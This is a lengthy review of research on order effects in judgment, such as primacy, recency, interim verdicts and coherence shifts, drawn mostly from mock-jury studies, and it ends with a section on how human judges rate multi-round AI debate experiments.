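| Short | Simple | Recency | Primacy |
| Short | Complex | Recency | Recency |
| Long | Simple | Shift towards primacy | Shift towards primacy |
| Long | Complex | Shift towards primacy | Shift towards primacy |

Some of the experiments described earlier fit the model well. Asch and Sullivan both found primacy when people answered at the end of a short, simple list of traits. Jensen and colleagues found recency when they asked auditors to revise their opinion after each of four items. But Schillemans found recency with 18 pieces of information, a series long enough that the model predicts a shift toward primacy.

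### How well the step-by-step predictions hold up

Because the model predicts the size as well as the direction of changes in judgment, average estimates from an experiment can test it quite closely. *A quantum probability model of causal reasoning* (2012) reports figures from a study by Bergus and colleagues (1998), in which 315 physicians estimated the probability that a woman had an infection. From her complaint alone, their average estimate was 0.67. Among those who next read her history and examination findings, the average rose to 0.78, then fell to 0.51 after they saw her laboratory results. Among those who saw the laboratory results first, it fell to 0.44, then rose to 0.59 after they read the history and examination findings.

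When the history came first, it raised the physicians' estimate from 0.67 by a third of the distance to certainty, and when the laboratory results came first, they lowered it by about a third. If the physicians were in evaluation mode, each item would have the same proportional effect when it came second, and their final estimates would be 0.51 with the laboratory results last and 0.63 with the history last. The first figure matches their actual estimate exactly, and the second is a little too high. Applying Bayes' rule to the strengths of evidence implied by the first changes gives about 0.58 in either order.

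A study of a murder case fits the model less closely. Maegherman, Ask and colleagues (2022), in *Law and order effects*, gave 407 law students a short account of a taxi driver shot in his car, followed by an incriminating and an exonerating pair of pieces of evidence, from sources such as an eyewitness and security cameras. The students rated the suspect's likely guilt from 0 to 100 after the account and again after each pair. The later pair had more influence: students who read the incriminating pair last finished at 52.5, and those who read the exonerating pair last finished at 42.3. The researchers had expected the first pair to have the most influence.

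When the incriminating pair came first, it raised the rating by about 46% of the distance to certainty. When the exonerating pair came first, it lowered the rating by about 45%. If the pairs had had the same proportional effects in second place, the final ratings would have differed by about 21 points, twice the actual difference. The model therefore predicted the direction correctly but overestimated the recency effect. The second pair moved opinions less than the same items did in first place, which could be because attention faded or because students resisted giving up their first view.

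Two more groups read alternating evidence, with one item of each kind in each pair. Based on the model, alternation should roughly halve the order effect. But students finished at 54.6 when the incriminating item came last in each pair and at 42.7 when the exonerating item did, a gap at least as large as the one between the groups that read each side in a block. This is weak evidence because Maegherman and colleagues did not report a separate test of the comparison, but it gives no sign that alternating the evidence protects a judge from recency.

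The order of the evidence did not significantly affect whether the students would convict. Jurors convict only if their rating crosses some threshold, and a juror who wants to be 90% sure would acquit at either 42 or 52. The students also gave no sign of knowing that the later items had influenced them more. They did not rate those items as more important, so asking them which evidence mattered most would not have revealed the bias.

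Other tests support the direction of the effect. *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) found recency for conflicting items, and the effect was larger when the items were further apart in value, as the product of p and n implies. Recency persisted even after training meant to help people understand the task. In *Learning from examples does not prevent order effects in belief revision* (2010), participants classified planes as hostile or commercial from two clues, the route and an identification signal, and received feedback on each trial. The results generally agreed with the model, and order still mattered after participants learned how reliable the clues were. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) reports that Schreiner and colleagues found that people often put disproportionate weight on the latest outcome.

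The model may still be wrong about why this happens. Trueblood and Busemeyer (2011) proposed a rival model that uses the mathematics of quantum probability but makes no claim about quantum physics in the brain. In their model, people take a different point of view for each kind of evidence, and switching between points of view changes the belief itself, so order matters. They tested it on 291 people who judged fictitious criminal cases with strong or weak arguments on each side. It fitted the results better than two earlier models of order effects with the same number of adjustable constants. This does not prove that people think this way, but it does mean that recency alone is poor evidence for the particular weights in Hogarth and Einhorn's formula.

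It can also be hard to know which of the model's processes a person used. *Adaptation to recent outcomes attenuates the lasting effect of initial experience* considers the model as an explanation for how people play a game in which each pump of a balloon carries a risk. Players could have updated after each pump, relied on their overall experience, or switched between the two. If an experimenter can choose among these after seeing the results, the model can fit almost any order effect.

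### Eight judgments compared with two

Qiao and Lagnado directly tested the effect of response mode. They wrote a criminal case loosely based on that of Sally Clark, an English mother wrongly convicted of killing her two baby sons, with four pieces of prosecution evidence and four of defence evidence. In their first study, 159 people read one side's evidence and then the other's. One group rated the probability of guilt and gave a verdict after every piece, while the other did so after each side's full set.

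The step-by-step judges gave an average probability of guilt of 0.67 when the prosecution came last and 0.48 when the defence came last. Their verdicts also depended on order. The end-of-sequence judges showed no reliable order effect on either measure.

This second group also gave a rating and a verdict midway, after the first side's evidence. Qiao and Lagnado needed that rating as a starting point for a calculation. So their experiment compared people who made eight judgments with people who made two, and it does not show what people would do if nobody asked them anything until the end.

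The lack of a reliable effect is weak evidence that there was none. The published statistics imply that the second group's final ratings differed by about 5 points out of 100, in the direction of recency, with a margin of error of about 10 points. The law students in the taxi-driver case also answered after each block of evidence, and their recency effect of 10 points falls within that range. The same effect may have been present in both experiments, but only the larger one was able to detect it.

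By the same arithmetic, the order effects in Qiao and Lagnado's two groups differed by about 14 points, with a standard error of about 7, so the difference is of borderline significance. They did find a clearly significant interaction between order, response mode and stage. This shows that response mode affected how ratings developed between the midpoint and the end, but it does not test the final ratings alone.

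At each judgment, participants also said how likely the new evidence would be if the defendant were guilty and if she were not. Those who judged step by step answered both questions for every piece of evidence and still showed a recency effect of 19 points. The questions are therefore not enough to prevent a recency effect, though they had seemed a promising way to get jurors to read evidence evenly.

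Qiao and Lagnado used the answers to calculate what each person's next rating should have been under Bayes' rule, given their previous rating. The step-by-step judges' ratings did not differ significantly from the calculated ones at any single stage. People who follow the rule will reach the same conclusion in either order only if each piece of evidence keeps the same strength wherever it appears. The judges' conclusions may have depended on order because they judged the same piece to be stronger when it came later. Alternatively, they may have departed slightly from the rule at each stage, and the departures added up. This second explanation is a serious possibility because the actual and calculated ratings differed significantly overall.

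In Qiao and Lagnado's second study, 93 people judged the first side's evidence piece by piece and then read the second side's evidence all at once. The final ratings averaged 60.7 out of 100 when the prosecution came last and 55.4 when the defence did, a difference that chance could easily produce. Qiao and Lagnado conclude that recency depends on taking the last set of evidence piece by piece. The result is compatible with that conclusion, but also with a recency effect of up to about 15 points. They had no group that read the first set all at once and the second piece by piece, and their explanation predicts recency in such a group.

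The calculated ratings in the second study give another reason for caution. Based on people's own estimates of how strong the evidence was, the defendant's probability of guilt should have been 0.70 when the prosecution came first and 0.49 when it came last, a primacy effect of 21 points. This effect did not appear in the actual ratings because people moved further towards the side they heard last than their own estimates justified, significantly so when that side was the defence. The small order effect may therefore be the result of two errors that offset each other. People may also have found it hard to estimate the likelihood of four pieces of evidence together, in which case the calculated figures mean little.

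An earlier comparison supports the main finding about step-by-step answers. Kerstholt and Jackson (1998), in *Judicial Decision Making*, asked some people to rate the probability of guilt after each witness statement and others to rate it after reading everything. According to Maegherman and colleagues, recency appeared in the group that answered after each statement. Kerstholt and Jackson suggested, much as Hogarth and Einhorn would, that people compare each new statement with their general impression so far and adjust that impression too much.

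### Primacy and recency in the courtroom

Sorting the courtroom experiments by when people answered resolves some of their disagreements, but it should resolve most of them if response mode were the main influence. Anderson found recency in 1959 when people gave successive judgments on prosecution and defence evidence, and Furnham repeated the finding in 1986.

Single judgments at the end of a sequence are much less predictable than step-by-step judgments. Tetlock's murder trial experiment produced primacy. Pennington (1982) argued in *Witnesses and Their Testimony* that earlier experiments had not properly reproduced courtroom procedure. He kept the structure of a criminal trial and varied the order of the witnesses and of their testimony. He also found primacy, with simulated jurors returning the most guilty verdicts when the strongest incriminating witnesses and testimony came first.

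Costabile and Klein (2005), in *Finishing Strong*, found the opposite. When they moved one critical piece of incriminating evidence from the first witness to the last, mock jurors convicted more often. *The effect of evidence order on jurors' verdicts* (2021) reports the same pattern. In its first studies, people read a homicide trial with two strong and two weak pieces of evidence, and gave more guilty verdicts when the last piece was strong. The researchers varied whether the fingerprints or the DNA was the strong evidence, so the effect did not depend on people generally trusting one type more. Another study, with a different trial and six pieces of evidence, also found a recency effect and no primacy effect.

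For a short, complex case with one answer at the end, the model predicts recency. Costabile and Klein's result fits this prediction, but Pennington's does not. Qiao and Lagnado suggest in the model's defence that their own case may not have been demanding enough to make people adjust as they went. But their case had eight pieces of evidence, including medical findings, so it meets Hogarth and Einhorn's definition of a complex task. The prediction cannot be tested if a task counts as complex only when recency appears.

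The delay between the last item and the judgment, which the model leaves out, may explain part of the disagreement. *Opinion Dynamics with Confirmation Bias*, a mathematical account of persuasion, summarises experiments in which people showed recency if they answered soon after the last item and primacy if they answered much later. The usual explanation is that memories of the last items fade while a longer-lasting impression of the first ones remains. This fits Schillemans's suggestion about the two-minute pause in Tetlock's experiment, but not the garage-sale results. Courtroom experiments rarely vary the delay, although real jurors may deliberate for days after the last witness.

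The strength of the evidence and the type of measure also matter. Wells, Wrightsman and Miene (1985) varied when the defence made its opening statement, and jurors were more likely to acquit if they heard it early. An opening statement tells jurors what to look for in the evidence but is not itself evidence, so its timing may have a different effect from the timing of a fingerprint or an alibi.

In one experiment, Charman and colleagues (2016), in *Evidence Evaluation and Evidence Integration in Legal Decision-Making*, presented DNA evidence and an alibi in different orders and found effects in both directions. The first item influenced how people evaluated the second, as it would if a first impression affected their interpretation, but the last item had more influence on their overall judgment of guilt. People can apparently interpret later evidence in the light of earlier evidence and still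 give the later evidence too much weight when they combine them. Hogarth and Einhorn's formula separates these two steps, with s(x_k) for the interpretation and w_k for the weighting, but their predictions mainly concern the weighting.

### Jurors who build a story

Nancy Pennington (not the Pennington of the 1982 experiment) and Reid Hastie offer a rival explanation. In their story model, jurors arrange the evidence into a causal account of what happened and choose the verdict that fits it, rather than keeping a running total of guilt. For example, a juror might see a quarrel, a purchased knife and a death as a motive that led to preparation and then a killing, instead of adding them up as three separate clues.

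Pennington and Hastie tested this in 1988 by presenting the same evidence either in the order of the events or in the order in which the witnesses gave their statements. People thought the evidence was stronger in story order. Most convicted when the prosecution's evidence formed a story, and most acquitted when the defence's did. A model in which each item has a fixed strength cannot easily explain this. One could reconcile the results with the belief-adjustment formula by assuming that an item's value, s(x_k), rises when the item fits its neighbours, but the formula gives no way to predict when that will happen.

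Qiao and Lagnado think the story model may explain why their second group showed no reliable order effect. People who answer after reading all the evidence can look for the account that best explains it, so which side spoke first should make little difference. People who must answer after every piece have less opportunity to do this, so they adjust one number. On this view both models are right, and which one applies depends on the response mode. However, Qiao and Lagnado did not design the experiments to decide between the models, and they did not ask people what story they had in mind.

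The story model can also predict primacy, which makes it hard to test with order effects alone. If the first side supplies a convincing story, jurors may adopt it and explain away evidence that does not fit. *Order as a Form of Persuasion* (2022) applies this reasoning to opening statements. It also describes how Engel and colleagues tested whether early evidence determines the story, which then determines the verdict. In their stolen-money case, early evidence swayed opinions halfway through but did not determine the verdict.

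Jurors can apparently replace one story with another. This may be easier than it sounds in a trial, because the same facts often support two accounts. The thief opened the safe with the regular access code, which points to an employee who knew the code but also to everyone else who knew it. A defence lawyer who speaks last can accept every fact in the prosecution's story except who the thief was.

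To separate the models, an experimenter could present the sides in both orders and vary whether each side's evidence comes in story order or witness order. The belief-adjustment model predicts that when people answer step by step, the side heard last gains an advantage in every version. The story model predicts that the side with the better-organised evidence gains the advantage, and that when people answer at the end, this organisation matters more than which side speaks last. Asking participants to write down what they think happened would show whether they had formed a story.

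### When the task does not produce primacy

A remedy for primacy may target a bias that the task does not produce. Most of the recent courtroom experiments found recency instead. Suppose that, without any remedy, judges rate guilt 10 points higher when the prosecution comes last, as the law students did. A warning about first impressions that shifts the balance by 10 points towards later evidence would remove a 10-point primacy effect, but here it would double the recency effect to 20 points.

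Changing the response mode carries the same risk. For a short list of simple items, a step-by-step response could counteract primacy by making people attend to each item, but the model predicts that it would overcorrect and produce recency. If people already answer after every item in a complex case, it is better to ask them to wait until the end, because the recency effect in Qiao and Lagnado's first study came from the step-by-step group. Early accountability may be less risky than a warning, because people aren't told which part of the evidence to distrust, and Kennedy found that accountability eliminated recency among her students.

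Correcting only one of two errors could make the final judgment worse. If judges interpret later evidence in light of the first item but then give the last item too much weight, as Charman and colleagues found, the two errors partly cancel. Suppose the interpretation error produces 6 points of primacy and the weighting error produces 16 points of recency, for a net recency effect of 10. An instruction that eliminated the interpretation error would leave all 16 points of recency, so verdicts would depend more on order than before, even though the instruction worked as intended.

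The safest course is to measure the order effect in the actual task before choosing a remedy, with half the judges seeing each order and all of them using the response mode planned for the real task. This takes more people than many of the experiments had. The law students' final ratings had a standard deviation of about 24 points, so a pilot study would need roughly 90 people in each order to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point effect. Qiao and Lagnado had about 40 people in each order for each response mode, enough to detect a large effect but not to rule out a moderate one.

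## What an interim verdict does to the final one

Asking judges for a view partway through might change their final judgment, which is partly why a pilot study should use the same response mode as the real task. To test for this effect, an experimenter can give all the judges the same evidence in the same order, ask only some of them for an interim verdict, and compare the two groups' final ratings.

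Suppose that judges who get no interim question rate guilt at an average of 50 out of 100 when the incriminating evidence comes first and 60 when it comes last, a recency effect of 10 points. An interim question might entrench their first view, moving the averages to 54 and 56. It might instead push them further toward the later evidence, moving the averages to 45 and 65. It might also change nothing. Researchers have reported all three kinds of result.

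Comparing judges who leaned toward guilt at the midpoint with judges who leaned toward innocence would not show whether giving an interim verdict changes the final one. Someone who distrusts defendants may lean toward guilt halfway and convict at the end, with or without being asked for an interim verdict.

### Favouring the current leader

The American Psychological Association's *Jurors Distort Evidence to Favor Their Tentative Verdict* (2001) describes two experiments by Kurt Carlson and Edward Russo. In the first, 126 students read a civil case and 122 read a criminal one. The second used 148 prospective jurors at a Wisconsin courthouse. After each witness statement, participants marked which side it favoured, which verdict they were leaning toward, and how confident they were that this verdict would win. At the end they gave a final verdict without looking back.

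Participants tended to read new evidence as favouring whichever side was already ahead, which Carlson and Russo call "predecisional distortion". Some distortion appeared in 75% of the students and 85% of the prospective jurors. Random errors alone would make about half of people appear to favour the leader, so these figures should be compared with 50%, not zero. The distortion grew with participants' confidence in the leading verdict, and was about twice as large in the prospective jurors as in the students.

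All the participants had just watched a court video telling them not to reach hasty conclusions. The video did not prevent the distortion, but the experimenters then worked against that instruction by asking after every item which verdict was leading.

Carlson and Russo recommend delaying any overall judgment for as long as possible. Their results show why a leaning can be harmful, but not that stating it adds to the harm, because every participant stated one. The Scientific American title *Tentative Verdicts Distort Jurors' Final Decisions* is stronger than the study's design supports. Prior beliefs could also explain part of the pattern, since a juror who sympathises with plaintiffs may both lean toward the plaintiff and find the plaintiff's witnesses convincing. Carlson and Russo suspect that the prospective jurors showed more distortion than the students because they arrived with firmer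 beliefs.

### Repeated verdicts on the same suspect

Yearsley and Pothos (2016), in *Zeno's paradox in decision making*, extended the task from Tetlock's murder-trial experiment by varying the number of interim verdicts. In their case, a man called Dixon has died of an overdose of sleeping pills. The prosecution claims that his flatmate, Smith, slipped the pills into his drink, while the defence claims that Dixon took them deliberately.

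Participants first said whether they thought Smith was guilty or innocent. Yearsley and Pothos analysed only those who answered "innocent", who were 95% of people in their first experiment and 89% in their second. These participants then read 12 pieces of weak evidence of Smith's guilt, such as an earlier conviction for assault. One group gave a second verdict only at the end. Five other groups also gave verdicts along the way, ranging from a single verdict at the halfway point to one after every piece. Each time, participants wrote a short reason and then saw a reminder of their answer.

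The researchers recruited 450 people for the first experiment and 581 for the second, and measured the share who answered "innocent" every time. In the first experiment, this share generally rose with the number of interim verdicts but dipped when the verdicts were most frequent.

This measure counts anyone who answered "guilty" once as having changed, even if they later returned to "innocent". More questions mean more chances to change, so the share who answered "innocent" every time might be expected to fall. Everyone in that share also gave "innocent" as their final answer, so a share above that of the group without interim verdicts means more people ended on "innocent" too. The first experiment is therefore evidence that interim verdicts can entrench a view through to the final verdict.

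The second experiment's results were less clear. A single interim verdict lowered the share, and further ones raised it again. The initial fall does not show that more people ended on "guilty", because some who abandoned "innocent" at the midpoint may have returned to it. Each group also had only 73 to 95 people, so chance could produce a difference of about 15 points between any two.

To explain the fall, Yearsley and Pothos suggest that each item in a series has less influence than the one before, and that giving a verdict resets this decline, so the evidence just after the verdict counts for more. If so, one interim verdict can make people more responsive to later evidence, while many can make them less so.

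Every participant in these experiments wrote down and justified an opening verdict before seeing the 12 pieces of evidence, so the experiments compare one early commitment with several. The order of the evidence was never reversed, and the view that became entrenched was an initial assumption of innocence. The experiments therefore do not show that an interim verdict would equally entrench a belief in guilt formed from the prosecution's evidence.

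### One rating or two

The best evidence for a stronger swing toward later evidence is in *Order Effects and the Evaluation Bias in Legal Decision Making* (Wojciechowski, White and colleagues, 2025). The participants were 40 criminal court judges, 18 prosecutors, 22 attorneys and 40 people without legal training, all in Poland. Each read summaries of six real criminal cases, divided into an incriminating part and an exonerating part, whose order varied. For three of the cases, participants rated guilt from 1 to 10 after the first part and again after the second. For the other three, they gave only the final rating.

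Participants showed a clear recency effect, and it was larger when they had rated the first part. If that part was incriminating, rating it rather than just reading it led them to judge the defendant less guilty at the end, and if it was exonerating, more guilty. The published statistics imply a recency effect of very roughly 10 points out of 100 without the interim rating and 20 with it.

Wojciechowski and colleagues call this increase the Evaluation Bias. White, Pothos and Busemeyer introduced the idea in 2014, in experiments on pairs of items with opposite emotional tones. When people rated the first item instead of just looking at it, they gave the second a more extreme rating. The second rating there covered only the second item, whereas in the legal cases it was supposed to cover all the evidence.

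That difference suggests a simpler explanation for the result. Someone who has already rated the first part may think the next question is only about the second part, despite the instruction to consider both. The two ratings would then differ more, even if the person's opinion of the whole case was the same.

The interim rating also interrupted the reading. In Luchins's experiments, an unrelated task between two descriptions was enough to turn primacy into recency. Participants who gave only one rating had no comparable interruption, so the pause may have produced some of the extra recency.

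Recency varied from case to case and was strongest in the case of a man accused of possessing drugs. In one part, he confesses to possessing amphetamine, and in the other, a laboratory finds that the powder was salt and caffeine. The laboratory result should settle what the powder was whether it comes before or after the confession. The order effect was smallest in a case where both parts indicated that the defendant had committed the crime and differed only on whether he had an accomplice.

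Legal training did not clearly reduce the order effect or the Evaluation Bias. The average order effect was 21 points out of 100 for lay people, 14 for judges, 12 for prosecutors and 8 for attorneys, but these differences were not statistically significant. The Evaluation Bias did not differ significantly between the groups either. With only 18 prosecutors and 22 attorneys, though, the study could easily have missed a real difference in either effect.

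Participants completed the booklets at home, so the researchers could not check whether they read the parts in order or gave the first rating before reading on. Many of them also came from the first author's professional network. Wojciechowski and colleagues therefore ran a follow-up with 52 psychology students, who worked through the same cases in small groups with an experimenter present. Both the recency effect and the Evaluation Bias appeared again, which makes it unlikely that careless reading at home caused them.

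Three weeks later, the students judged the cases again with the names changed and with either the order or the number of ratings switched. The recency effect remained, but the Evaluation Bias disappeared. Many students recognised the cases, and all had already judged the evidence once. The Evaluation Bias depends on the difference between judging evidence and only reading it, so it may disappear when people have already judged all the evidence.

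### Quantum probability in plain words

Both teams based their predictions on quantum probability, the mathematics that Trueblood and Busemeyer had used to model order effects. In these models, a juror's opinion changes when the juror states it, whereas ordinary probability theory allows a juror to state an opinion without changing it.

A juror's state of mind can be represented as an arrow on a sheet of paper. One direction stands for "innocent", and a direction at right angles to it stands for "guilty". Each piece of evidence turns the arrow. The closer the arrow is to a direction, the more likely the juror is to give that answer, with a probability equal to the squared cosine of the angle between the arrow and that direction. Once the juror answers, the arrow jumps to the direction of that answer.

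Suppose that a series of incriminating clues turns the arrow 45 degrees away from "innocent". If the juror gives a verdict only at the end, the probability of "innocent" is 50%. If the juror also gives one halfway, the arrow has turned only 22.5 degrees by then, and the probability of "innocent" is 85%. That answer sends the arrow back to its starting point. The second half of the evidence gives another 85% chance, so the probability of answering "innocent" both times is 73%. For N evenly spaced verdicts and a total turn of γ, the formula is

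P("innocent" every time) = [cos²(γ/N)]^N.

With 12 verdicts the probability reaches 95%, and it approaches certainty as the number of verdicts grows. Physicists call the equivalent result the quantum Zeno effect, in which continuous observation stops an unstable particle from decaying. Yearsley and Pothos also allowed for mistaken answers in their full model. In the first experiment, they estimated a 3% chance that an answer would not match the person's belief. At that rate, someone whose belief never changed would still have about a 30% chance of giving at least one mistaken answer in 12, which could explain the dip when verdicts were most frequent.

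In this simple version of the model, the same jump can also strengthen a swing toward later evidence, or weaken it, depending on where the arrow lies before the interim answer. Suppose "guilty" lies at 0 degrees and "innocent" at 90, and the exonerating evidence turns the arrow 60 degrees toward "innocent". If the incriminating evidence has left the arrow at −10 degrees, it will finish at 50 degrees, which gives a 59% probability of "innocent". An interim answer of "guilty" moves the arrow to 0 first, so it finishes at 60 degrees and the probability is 75%. If the arrow starts at +10 degrees instead, the same interim answer lowers the final probability from 88% to 75%.

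The experimental results hold even if this model is wrong. In *Intermediate Judgments Inhibit Belief Updating* (2016), a conference paper on their first experiment, Yearsley and Pothos consider the possibility that people remember their earlier answers and want to appear consistent. They argue that this memory would have to override the evidence seen before the verdict, not just add to it. Jurors might do something like this without any quantum rule. A juror who is 70% sure that Smith is innocent might answer "innocent" and then treat the matter as settled. The doubts raised by successive weak clues would then no longer accumulate, so each clue would have to overturn the verdict alone.

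The data from the first experiment favoured the quantum model over a rival by about 340,000 to 1. In the rival model, however, answering has no effect on belief, so this is better evidence that answering affects belief than that the quantum explanation is correct. Yearsley and Pothos also treated one of the six data points as an outlier when they fitted the models.

Wojciechowski and colleagues looked for further support by comparing their six cases. Those with a larger Evaluation Bias also had a larger order effect, with a correlation of 0.84, as one might expect if the same process caused both. They call this finding preliminary, but it is weaker still because the two measures overlap. They measured the Evaluation Bias as half the difference between the order effect with two ratings and the order effect with one, then compared it with the order effect with two ratings. Even if the bias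 were unrelated to the order effect with one rating, the order effect with two would rise by 2 points for each point of bias, close to the observed 2.2.

### A leaning with no detectable effect

Engel, Glöckner and Timme (2017) describe the stolen-money experiments more fully in *Defendant Should Have the Last Word*. In two online studies, with 221 and 332 participants, they asked roughly half the participants midway through the evidence which way they were leaning. These participants could choose guilty or not guilty and were told that their leaning was not binding. Everyone answered anonymously and saw each piece of evidence only once.

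The first study compared two orders of evidence, one with the incriminating items first and one balanced. The second added a group that saw the exonerating items first. The second study's average final estimates of the probability of guilt, out of 100, were as follows.

| Order of evidence | No interim question | Asked for a leaning |
|---|---|---|
| Incriminating first | 54.0 | 53.3 |
| Balanced | 64.5 | 59.4 |
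| Exonerating first | 68.7 | 64.1 |

The top and bottom rows differ by about 15 points without the question and 11 with it, a recency effect in both cases. The 4-point change is much too small to distinguish from chance. Its margin of error is about 14 points, so the results are compatible with the question removing the recency effect or increasing it by 10 points. Engel and colleagues found no effect in the first study either, but the two studies together do not show that an interim question is harmless.

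Among participants who stated a leaning, 60.5% of those who saw the incriminating evidence first leaned toward conviction, compared with 11.9% of those who saw the exonerating evidence first. By the end the positions had reversed. The first group estimated a 53.3% probability of guilt and had a final conviction rate of about 33%, while the second estimated 64.1% and had a final conviction rate of about 58%.

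Engel and colleagues describe this as correcting for the bias in the early evidence. But the two groups overcorrected. Although they had seen the same facts, they finished 11 points apart because each gave more weight to the evidence it saw last, a recency effect.

Within each order, people who had leaned toward guilt gave final estimates about 24 points higher than people who had leaned the other way. The researchers did not assign the leanings, so this gap does not show that stating a leaning entrenched it. People who found the prosecution's evidence more convincing would probably have given higher estimates even if nobody had asked which way they leaned.

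### Coherence shifts

Judges can start to favour one side without stating a view. Dan Simon and his colleagues studied this in experiments that *It Must Have Been Him* (Carbone, 2015) describes in detail. Participants first read unrelated short stories and rated the strength of several kinds of evidence in them, such as how likely an eyewitness's identification was to be correct. They later read a case containing the same kinds of evidence, with reasonable arguments on both sides, and rated the evidence again.

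Participants' ratings of different items were largely unrelated at first, but became more consistent with one another as the case went on. People who eventually acquitted came to see the exonerating evidence as stronger and the incriminating evidence as weaker, while people who convicted shifted in the opposite direction. Psychologists call this a coherence shift. Participants split about evenly between conviction and acquittal, yet in one of the studies nearly all of them chose one of the top two ratings for their confidence.

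Simon's explanation is that conclusions and evidence influence each other. If a juror believes that the defendant's fingerprints were on the weapon, an alibi becomes harder to accept. Doubt about the alibi then makes guilt more plausible, which makes the fingerprint evidence more convincing. This can produce a primacy effect if the first evidence sets the direction, but later evidence can still reverse it.

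Some change in the ratings is reasonable, even though Carbone argues that people should not rate the same evidence very differently once it appears in a trial. A strong alibi, for example, is a good reason to doubt a fingerprint match. But it is worrying that people became highly confident in opposite conclusions from the same mixed evidence.

Simon found coherence shifts before participants had given a final verdict, and also when he presented the task as a memory test and asked for no decision. Engel and colleagues found shifts averaging 4% of the rating scale in their first study and 5% in their second, with no significant difference between people who had stated a leaning and people who had not. They measured the shifts only after the final verdict, so participants may have adjusted some ratings to justify their decision. The memory version of Simon's experiment avoids this problem.

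Removing an interim question may therefore leave much of the distortion in place. In Carbone's first study, the interim leanings of 306 mock jurors influenced how they judged later ambiguous evidence. The jurors were unaware that their views of the evidence had shifted.

Carbone also tested two possible remedies. One was pre-exposure accountability: he told some jurors at the beginning that they would have to justify their decision to a group of lawyers. He had expected this to make coherence shifts larger, because people would want to seem decisive, but it had no reliable effect in either direction. Early accountability may therefore not stop people from reinterpreting evidence, even where it reduces an order effect. Carbone randomised the order of the evidence to study coherence, so the result does not directly contradict Tetlock's.

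He asked other jurors to play devil's advocate by looking for flaws in each item, but this did not reduce the shifts either. Simon roughly halved the shifts by asking people, near the end of a case, to consider that the other side might be right. The different instructions may explain the different results, since a juror can find flaws in every item and still excuse the flaws in evidence for the favoured side.

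### Why the results might differ

The experiments asked for different kinds of answers and followed them with different kinds of evidence.

| Experiment | Interim answer | Evidence after it | Final judgments compared with people not asked midway? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlson and Russo | Leading verdict and confidence, after every item | More witness statements | No | New evidence read in the leader's favour |
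| Yearsley and Pothos | Guilty or innocent, 1 to 11 times, with reasons | More weak incriminating items | Yes | Entrenchment in the first experiment, a mixed pattern in the second |
| Wojciechowski and colleagues | One rating from 1 to 10 | A block supporting the other side | Yes | Stronger swing toward the later evidence |
| Engel and colleagues | One non-binding choice of guilty or not guilty | The rest of a 12-item case | Yes | No detectable change |

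The two studies may disagree less than they appear to. An interim rating seems to have added roughly 10 points of recency in the Polish study. The stolen-money experiment detected no change, but it could have missed an effect of up to about that size.

The strength of the next piece of evidence could explain why Yearsley and Pothos found entrenchment while Wojciechowski and colleagues found the opposite. A weak clue may not overturn a verdict that someone has just given, but a block of exonerating evidence can, and it may look even more striking to someone who has just put a number on the defendant's guilt. The belief-adjustment model also predicts a stronger response to evidence that contradicts the current view.

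The type of answer may also matter. When jurors choose between guilty and innocent, one who is barely convinced gives the same answer as one who is certain. A rating records that doubt, but using the same scale twice encourages people to contrast the two halves of the case. Engel and colleagues asked for a choice first and a percentage later, which makes that contrast less natural.

The studies also differ in how strongly they committed people to their interim verdicts. Yearsley and Pothos made people give reasons and reminded them of each answer, whereas Engel and colleagues told participants they were free to change their minds. None of these studies made anyone announce an interim verdict to an audience. People in Tetlock's 1989 experiment defended opinions they expected someone else to see, so a public interim verdict might be harder to abandon than a private one.

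The number of interim answers does not fully explain order effects. Engel and colleagues describe a 1969 experiment by Stone in which mock jurors marked a tentative verdict after reading each side's case, and the side that came first had the advantage. But Kerstholt and Jackson's step-by-step group showed recency, and their end-of-sequence group did so only if they had received background information. The effect of a response mode can apparently depend on the content of the case.

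One experiment could separate several of these explanations. It would present a single case in both orders and assign people to groups at random. At the midpoint, one group would give a two-way verdict, another would give a numerical rating and a third would answer a neutral question, while a fourth would read straight through. Further groups could give interim verdicts after every item, with or without written reasons. Everyone would then rate the whole case on the same scale. If the neutral question increased recency as much as the numerical rating did, the interruption would be enough to explain the increase.

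Some legal systems require an interim verdict. A German judge may admit a criminal charge for trial only if the defendant's guilt appears sufficiently likely. Engel and colleagues conclude that legal systems need not worry about such provisional assessments, because people will correct for any bias. Their experiments support that advice only weakly, because a judge's official decision to admit a charge may be harder to disown than an anonymous and explicitly non-binding answer in an online study.

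## People as judges of multi-round AI debates

Researchers who study AI debate with human judges also often collect interim verdicts, usually to measure how much the debate changed people's minds. The four studies described below differ in whether judges answered after every round or only at the end, whether debaters wrote their speeches in turn or at the same time, and whether judges could stop early. These differences affect which order effects can arise and which remedies a judge could follow. None of the four tested accountability, suspended judgment or response mode as a remedy for order effects, so any advice about using them in AI debate is an inference from trials, audits and other tasks.

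### How people judge debates in experiments

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) ran debates about science fiction stories that the judge had not read. Two debaters who had read the story defended different answers to a question about it and could show the judge short quotations. In 154 debates the debaters were people, standing in for future AI systems, and in another 87 they were copies of GPT-4. The 19 participants, 12 of them from New York University's debate team, served as both debaters and judges.

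Judges gave a probability for each answer before the debate and after every round, and the debaters could see these probabilities. The debaters wrote their opening statements at the same time and then took turns, but the judge saw each later pair of speeches only when both were ready. After every round, the judge could end the debate or ask for another round. The debates between people lasted 2.7 rounds on average, and judges chose the correct answer in 84% of them.

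The judges earned an hourly wage whatever they decided, but a leaderboard ranked them by their average score. The score for one debate was

score = log₂(p) − 0.05t,

where p is the probability the judge finally gave to the correct answer and t is the number of times the judge asked to continue. A judge who stops immediately at 50% scores −1. One who continues twice and finishes at 90% on the correct answer scores about −0.25.

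*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used the same kind of story but fixed the debates at three rounds, partly because Michael's judges had tended to stop too soon. The debaters were language models that wrote their speeches simultaneously in each round. Judges gave a single probability at the end. In one version they could also comment or ask questions between rounds, but this made no difference to their accuracy, which was about 88%. Khan and colleagues recruited 30 judges and kept 21, selected for their agreement with one another and the quality of their explanations rather than their accuracy.

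In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), 51 people judged claims about COVID-19 in 448 debate sessions. They gave a verdict and a confidence rating before each debate, wrote comments in each of three rounds, then gave a final verdict and explained it in writing. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1%.

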